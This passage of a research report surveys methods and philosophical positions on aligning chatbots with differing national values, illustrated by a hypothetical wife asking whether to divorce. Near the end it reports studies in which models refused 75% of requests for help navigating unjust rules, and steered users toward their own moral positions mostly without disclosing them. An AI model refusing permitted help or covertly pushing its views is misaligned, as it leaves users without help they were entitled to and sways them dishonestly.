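| Only ratings that contradict the general model | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| The full method, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Most of the overall gain came from ordinary training on the country's ratings, and the full method added 1.3 points. Where local raters departed from the general model, the finished reward model still contradicted their ratings about 70% of the time. Oh and colleagues don't see this as a failure, because a strong disagreement may reflect an error or a preference for harmful content, and they warn that very high agreement with local raters in these cases could indicate a biased model. This caution is a drawback for contested moral questions, because if Chilean raters strongly preferred an answer on abortion that the general model scored far lower, the method would treat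 that preference as one of the least reliable in the data.

### Panels of simulated people

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, use no further training. They draw on World Values Survey data to describe four people from a country: one young, one middle-aged, one older and one who represents the country as a whole. They prompt the model to answer as each person, then move its default choice towards the average of the four.

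Using a panel addresses a known weakness of cultural prompting. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite research showing that a persona in the prompt shifts a model's moral decisions more than the same characteristics shift real people's. They therefore hold back when the panel is divided. If $\Delta$ is the true distance between the model's default and the country's preference, $\tau^2$ is the variance among personas and $N$ is their number, the best share of the panel's correction to apply is

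$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+\tau^2/N}.$$

With four personas and $\Delta=1$, the share is 80% when the variance is 1 and 50% when it is 4. Nobody knows $\Delta$ in practice, so the actual system only approximates this rule.

The main test used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, on which millions of people around the world have given their views. Across 20 countries, the panel reduced the mismatch with national preferences by 10% to 24% for six of seven models and by 3% for the smallest, leaving at least three-quarters of it in every case. The panel did better than a paragraph describing the country's values, which barely changed the model's answers in the same setting.

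### From test questions to advice

Dao-Sy and colleagues also report improvements over the unmodified model on GlobalOpinionQA, on judging social norms and on a test of free-form writing. Of the tests used for the methods above, the writing test is the closest to ordinary conversation. But the method adjusts the scores of options or candidate answers, so a panel, like a labeller, can't pick advice that no candidate gives.

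A few studies have tested cultural prompting on advice. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of mental-health attitudes, gave models the same information in English and in Chinese. When prompted in English, the models judged a friend's depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Telling a model to answer as a Chinese person also seemed to shift its assessment, though the effect may depend on the model. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, mentioning Nigeria also shifted the advice but did not remove its individualist lean. Nobody has shown that a better cultural fit on survey questions predicts an equal improvement in advice about a marriage.

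### Guessing a user's values from a country

Users seldom say where they are from when they ask for advice, so a developer who wanted to adapt every answer would have to infer the country from language or location. Language is a poor guide because Arabic, Spanish and English are each spoken in many countries with different values. Tao and colleagues also point out that many people use English at work without sharing American values.

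Knowing the user's country doesn't solve the problem either. By the survey figures at the start of this report, a chatbot that assumed every Egyptian considers abortion never justifiable would misjudge one in three. Russians are so divided that any single assumption would misjudge most of them. People who ask a chatbot about divorce may also be less typical of their country than the average survey respondent, for instance because they don't want to ask their relatives.

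Models told to answer as someone of a particular nationality sometimes produce caricatures. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Gemini described a Dutch person's ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. When answering as a Russian, Llama several times began with "Comrade". Users can easily spot these clichés, but a user would find it much harder to notice that a chatbot had played down the option of leaving a marriage because it treated her as a traditional Indonesian.

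A chatbot could instead rely on what a user has said about their own life. This avoids judging people by their country, but models are not yet good at it. Varadarajan and colleagues found this with GPT-5.2, even when they explicitly listed the user's norms.

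## Arguments over what a model should say when societies disagree

A chatbot's answers on divorce can differ widely from Nigerian opinion without being bad answers for Nigerians. Surveys can measure the difference, but calling it a fault depends on a view of how a chatbot should serve its users, and people who accept every measurement can still disagree about that. Johnson argues that evaluations should reveal whose values a model enacts and leave aside what the model ought to be. Researchers can follow this rule, but developers still have to decide how their models will answer.

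### A common view and a correct one

"Most people think this is wrong" is easily mistaken for "this is wrong". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, an experimental model trained on crowd workers' judgments of everyday situations to answer moral questions. The paper calls this approach descriptive because it starts from facts such as "people think abandoning babies is bad" rather than the claim that abandoning babies is bad. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues object that telling a user something is wrong is prescriptive, whatever the training data recorded. They also deny that the average judgment is inherently correct, since in some parts of Europe, for example, most people hold anti-Roma views.

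In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), who works at DeepMind, argues that data on what people choose or believe can't make an AI system ethical, because people may be mistaken. Gabriel also rejects trying to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Even someone who had found it could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it in would impose it on people who disagree. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

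A hypothetical case helps to compare the options. A woman lives in a country where 80% of people reject divorce. She tells a chatbot that she has been unhappy with her husband for years and asks whether to leave him. He is not violent, and she doesn't mention her religion or what she thinks of divorce.

Gabriel describes three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people already share for different reasons. Another is to use the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance and consider what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the wife, the husband, a child or a devout neighbour would probably want the chatbot to be truthful about her options, but might not want it to recommend one. The third is to combine people's views by voting or discussion. This has the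 aggregation problems described earlier, and the result depends on who votes, since the 80% would win a national vote but might not win a worldwide one.

All three start from the belief that people are free and equal, which someone who thinks wives should defer to their husbands may not share. Gabriel answers that nobody has to give up their wider morality, because people only need to agree on principles for the behaviour of AI. That works for many disagreements, but it helps less here because people disagree about whether the decision is the wife's to make.

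### Three meanings of pluralism

Many people on all sides want models to be pluralistic, but they mean different things by it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism, including one named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What the wife would get |
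|---|---|---|
| Overton | Covers all the reasonable answers | The cases for staying, for leaving and for anything in between |
| Steerable | Answers from a chosen perspective | A Catholic answer or a secular one, depending on the setting |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | "Stay" with a probability of 80%, "leave" with 20% |

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists GlobalOpinionQA as a test of distributional pluralism. A model that always set out both sides could score badly on this test while being fully pluralistic in the Overton sense. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, such as when piloting a survey. They warn that a distributionally pluralistic model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Its advice on a marriage would also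 depend on chance, as it would if a reward model were picked at random.

### Reflecting the society the model serves

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, make a detailed case for letting communities shape the models they use. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they write in their own names. They doubt that people would agree on a single ethics even with unlimited time and information, and they think societies hold together through conventions, courts and compromise rather than shared values. They borrow the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin morality, general principles such as preventing harm, and thick morality, a community's own ideas of duty, honour and piety. They argue that supposedly neutral principles always include assumptions from some community's thick morality. They expect a model limited to one society's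 norms to seem rude or obtuse in another, and a model that has to suit everyone to be bland.

A reply in this spirit would start from how the people around the wife understand marriage. It might ask whether relatives could mediate, give weight to how divorce would affect her standing, and lean towards advising her to try again.

Critics of cultural imperialism also argue from colonial history. Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, points out that colonial powers changed the moral beliefs of the peoples they ruled, and argues that AI companies do something similar when they treat Western ethics as universal and sell closed models that customers can't adapt to their own values. Varshney proposes open models that communities can train further. One example is UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made for East Africa by training Llama 2 on Kiswahili text. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026)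 extends the worry to minorities within a country. It argues that cultural and religious rights let minorities run their own institutions free of the majority's norms, but offer little protection against a technology that changes knowledge from within.

The main reply is that a local majority has no more authority over its own dissenters than a foreign company has. The wife may belong to the 20%. Gabriel argues that some practices are oppressive even when a society widely supports them, and *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a system reflecting majority values can place serious burdens on minorities. Even the wife's own acceptance of her marriage might not settle the matter, since people with few opportunities learn to want less, an observation Gabriel cites from the economist Amartya Sen. Varshney acknowledges dissent within Hinduism, the tradition on which the proposal draws, where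 critics object to the treatment of women and of Dalits, the groups below the caste hierarchy.

Leibo and colleagues can answer that a community is not a country. They would divide authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, and keep local customisation within wider social limits. This protects the wife better but weakens the original idea. If she has the final say, the model reflects her views rather than her society's, and if her congregation or government has it, the objection still applies. Leibo and colleagues also deny being relativists, on the grounds that they aim to keep conflict from getting out of control. That aim doesn't help her much, since a society could keep unhappy wives in their marriages for generations without any unrest.

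### Setting out the range of reasonable views

Sorensen and colleagues see advice as a natural use for Overton pluralism. They argue that chatbots often sway people with confident but inconsistent advice, and that offering a range of answers encourages people to deliberate. The wife would read reasons to stay, such as her vows and her children, along with reasons to leave and alternatives such as a trial separation. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train models to answer like this, which works even for a single small model.

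Deciding which answers count as reasonable is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it, and they let developers add restrictions. They suggest polling a population and setting a minimum level of support as one method, but leave open which population to poll. With a threshold of 25%, a poll in the wife's country would exclude the case for leaving, while a poll in another country might include the view that a wife needs her husband's permission to go.

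Including weakly supported views can also create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model could indicate how much support each view has, but this could put pressure on the user. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* cites research showing that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most others try to avoid it. Telling the wife that four in five people in her country reject divorce would be accurate, but it might have the same effect as advising her to stay.

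Some researchers want answers to respect local culture and cover other views. Under a scoring guide in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), an answer fails if it touches on mainstream local taboos or ignores opposing mainstream perspectives. Where divorce is taboo, a reply to the wife could fail for mentioning divorce or for leaving it out.

Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral, and claim only that it can be a fairer way to respond. That modest defence is persuasive. If the model includes an argument the wife finds absurd, she can dismiss it, but she can't consider one that it leaves out. This is a reason for the model to include a wide range of arguments.

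### Holding to common standards

*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposes human rights as a standard for models everywhere. It treats rights as a set of especially important claims with widespread support, not as the whole of ethics. Gabriel, a co-author, had earlier called human rights a promising overlapping consensus, meaning that people can support them for different reasons. Some endorse them because they believe that life is sacred, and others see them as a proven way to promote welfare.

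Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives men and women equal rights in marriage and at its dissolution. Applying it would mainly rule out certain replies to the wife, such as one telling her that the decision to leave belongs to her husband, even if most people in her country think so. It wouldn't settle whether she should leave, because it doesn't cover when a marriage should end.

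Varshney regards this standard as another Western export, and criticises Anthropic for including the Universal Declaration in Claude's constitution. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that Western governments and organisations have sometimes used human rights for political ends, but point out that the Declaration's drafting committee included representatives from China, Chile, Lebanon and India, and that anti-colonial movements have also relied on human rights. This history doesn't settle whether the rights are justified, but it makes them hard to dismiss as simply Western. An outsider who rejects them on behalf of the wife's culture is also speaking for her without asking her.

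Human rights also need interpreting, as companies' written rules do. Razeghi's *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) cites evidence that in a substantial share of preference data, the principles either conflict or favour neither answer. The wife's freedom and her children's interests could conflict in this way. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes relying only on negative rights, which protect people from interference, because more countries could accept them. Gabriel notes that negative rights have wide support but give little guidance, while positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have less support. Defenders of common standards can accept limited guidance, since a rule that excludes the worst replies is useful even if it doesn't pick the best one.

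### Keeping out of the question

Talat and colleagues would prefer models not to make moral judgments at all. They argue that ethical views develop through debate, and that a model trained on past judgments gives people no way to contest them. No one can hold a model to account either, whereas a friend who tells the wife to leave may have to answer to her later. The chatbot could still explain the divorce laws, help her think through her worries and suggest a counsellor, without advising her whether to leave. Company rules on neutrality have a similar aim.

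In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested how far six recent models keep their own positions out of their advice. They made each model choose a side on 220 contested questions, then asked the same questions in new conversations, posing as a user who leaned one way or the other. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies on public policy. On moral dilemmas, however, all six models pushed their chosen side more than four times as hard as on policy. Of the replies that criticised the user's position on a hypothetical question, 85% did not disclose the model's own view.

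The exact figures are uncertain because other models scored these replies and all the questions were in English. But all six models argued either side at nearly full strength when asked to, so inability does not explain their replies. Pradhan and colleagues note that companies publicly test their models for political bias, but report finding no comparable test for moral advice.

Keeping out hurts people who have nobody else to ask. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), models declined 75% of requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, to the detriment of the users who faced those rules. Withholding a verdict is milder than refusing to help, but if the wife's family and clergy all tell her to stay, a chatbot may be her only source of a different opinion. Supporters of keeping out can reply that she is also the person a confident chatbot could most easily sway. Pradhan and colleagues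 suggest that models should at least disclose when their own position shapes their advice, though the researchers don't expect disclosure to remove that influence.

### If the husband is violent

If instead the husband beats her, all four positions support telling her that she doesn't have to put up with it and helping her find safety.

Gabriel's first example of something most people agree on across societies is protection from physical violence, so the argument for common standards is clearest in the case of a woman who is being beaten. Among those who favour local values, Varshney says Hindu ethics includes a duty common to all not to harm other living beings, alongside duties that depend on context, and Leibo and colleagues allow for wider social limits. Sorensen and colleagues let developers exclude answers for safety, so a model that sets out the range of reasonable views could leave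 out the view that she should endure the beatings. Even Talat and colleagues, who oppose moral verdicts, support building in safety features, which they compare to seat belts. Giving her the number of a women's refuge would likewise offer protection without any moral reasoning.

The positions agree less once she is safe, when a reply based on local values might still favour separation and mediation over divorce, while one based on human rights would stress her equal right to end the marriage. But even if a survey found that most people in her country accept wife-beating, few supporters of any position would want the chatbot to tell her to stay. So those who want models to reflect local views or present the range of views already accept some standard besides public opinion, and disagree with defenders of human rights mainly about how much that standard should cover.

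### What more data could settle

Several of these disputes are partly about facts. Supporters of human rights say that their standard has support across cultures, and researchers could check this with surveys that cover particular cases as well as general principles. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including justice and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Regions including Africa and South America were under-represented. If people in many countries agreed that a wife should be free to leave a violent husband but not an unhappy marriage, a shared standard would have to be narrow.

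Leibo and colleagues also treat it as an empirical question whether people's moral views would eventually converge. Researchers could follow people who disagree about divorce and see whether better information and long discussion bring them closer. They could also later ask people like the wife whether a verdict or a range of views had helped them more.

What a chatbot should tell a woman considering divorce might still depend on disputed values. If she stays and is content, she may have made a good decision, or she may have learned to want less. Researchers could record how she feels, but to say which had happened they would need a view about what makes a life go well. They would also need more than survey data to decide how much authority the majority should have over her. If a survey found that 95% of her society opposed divorce instead of 80%, that would matter to someone who thinks a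 chatbot should speak for her society, but not to someone who thinks the choice is hers.
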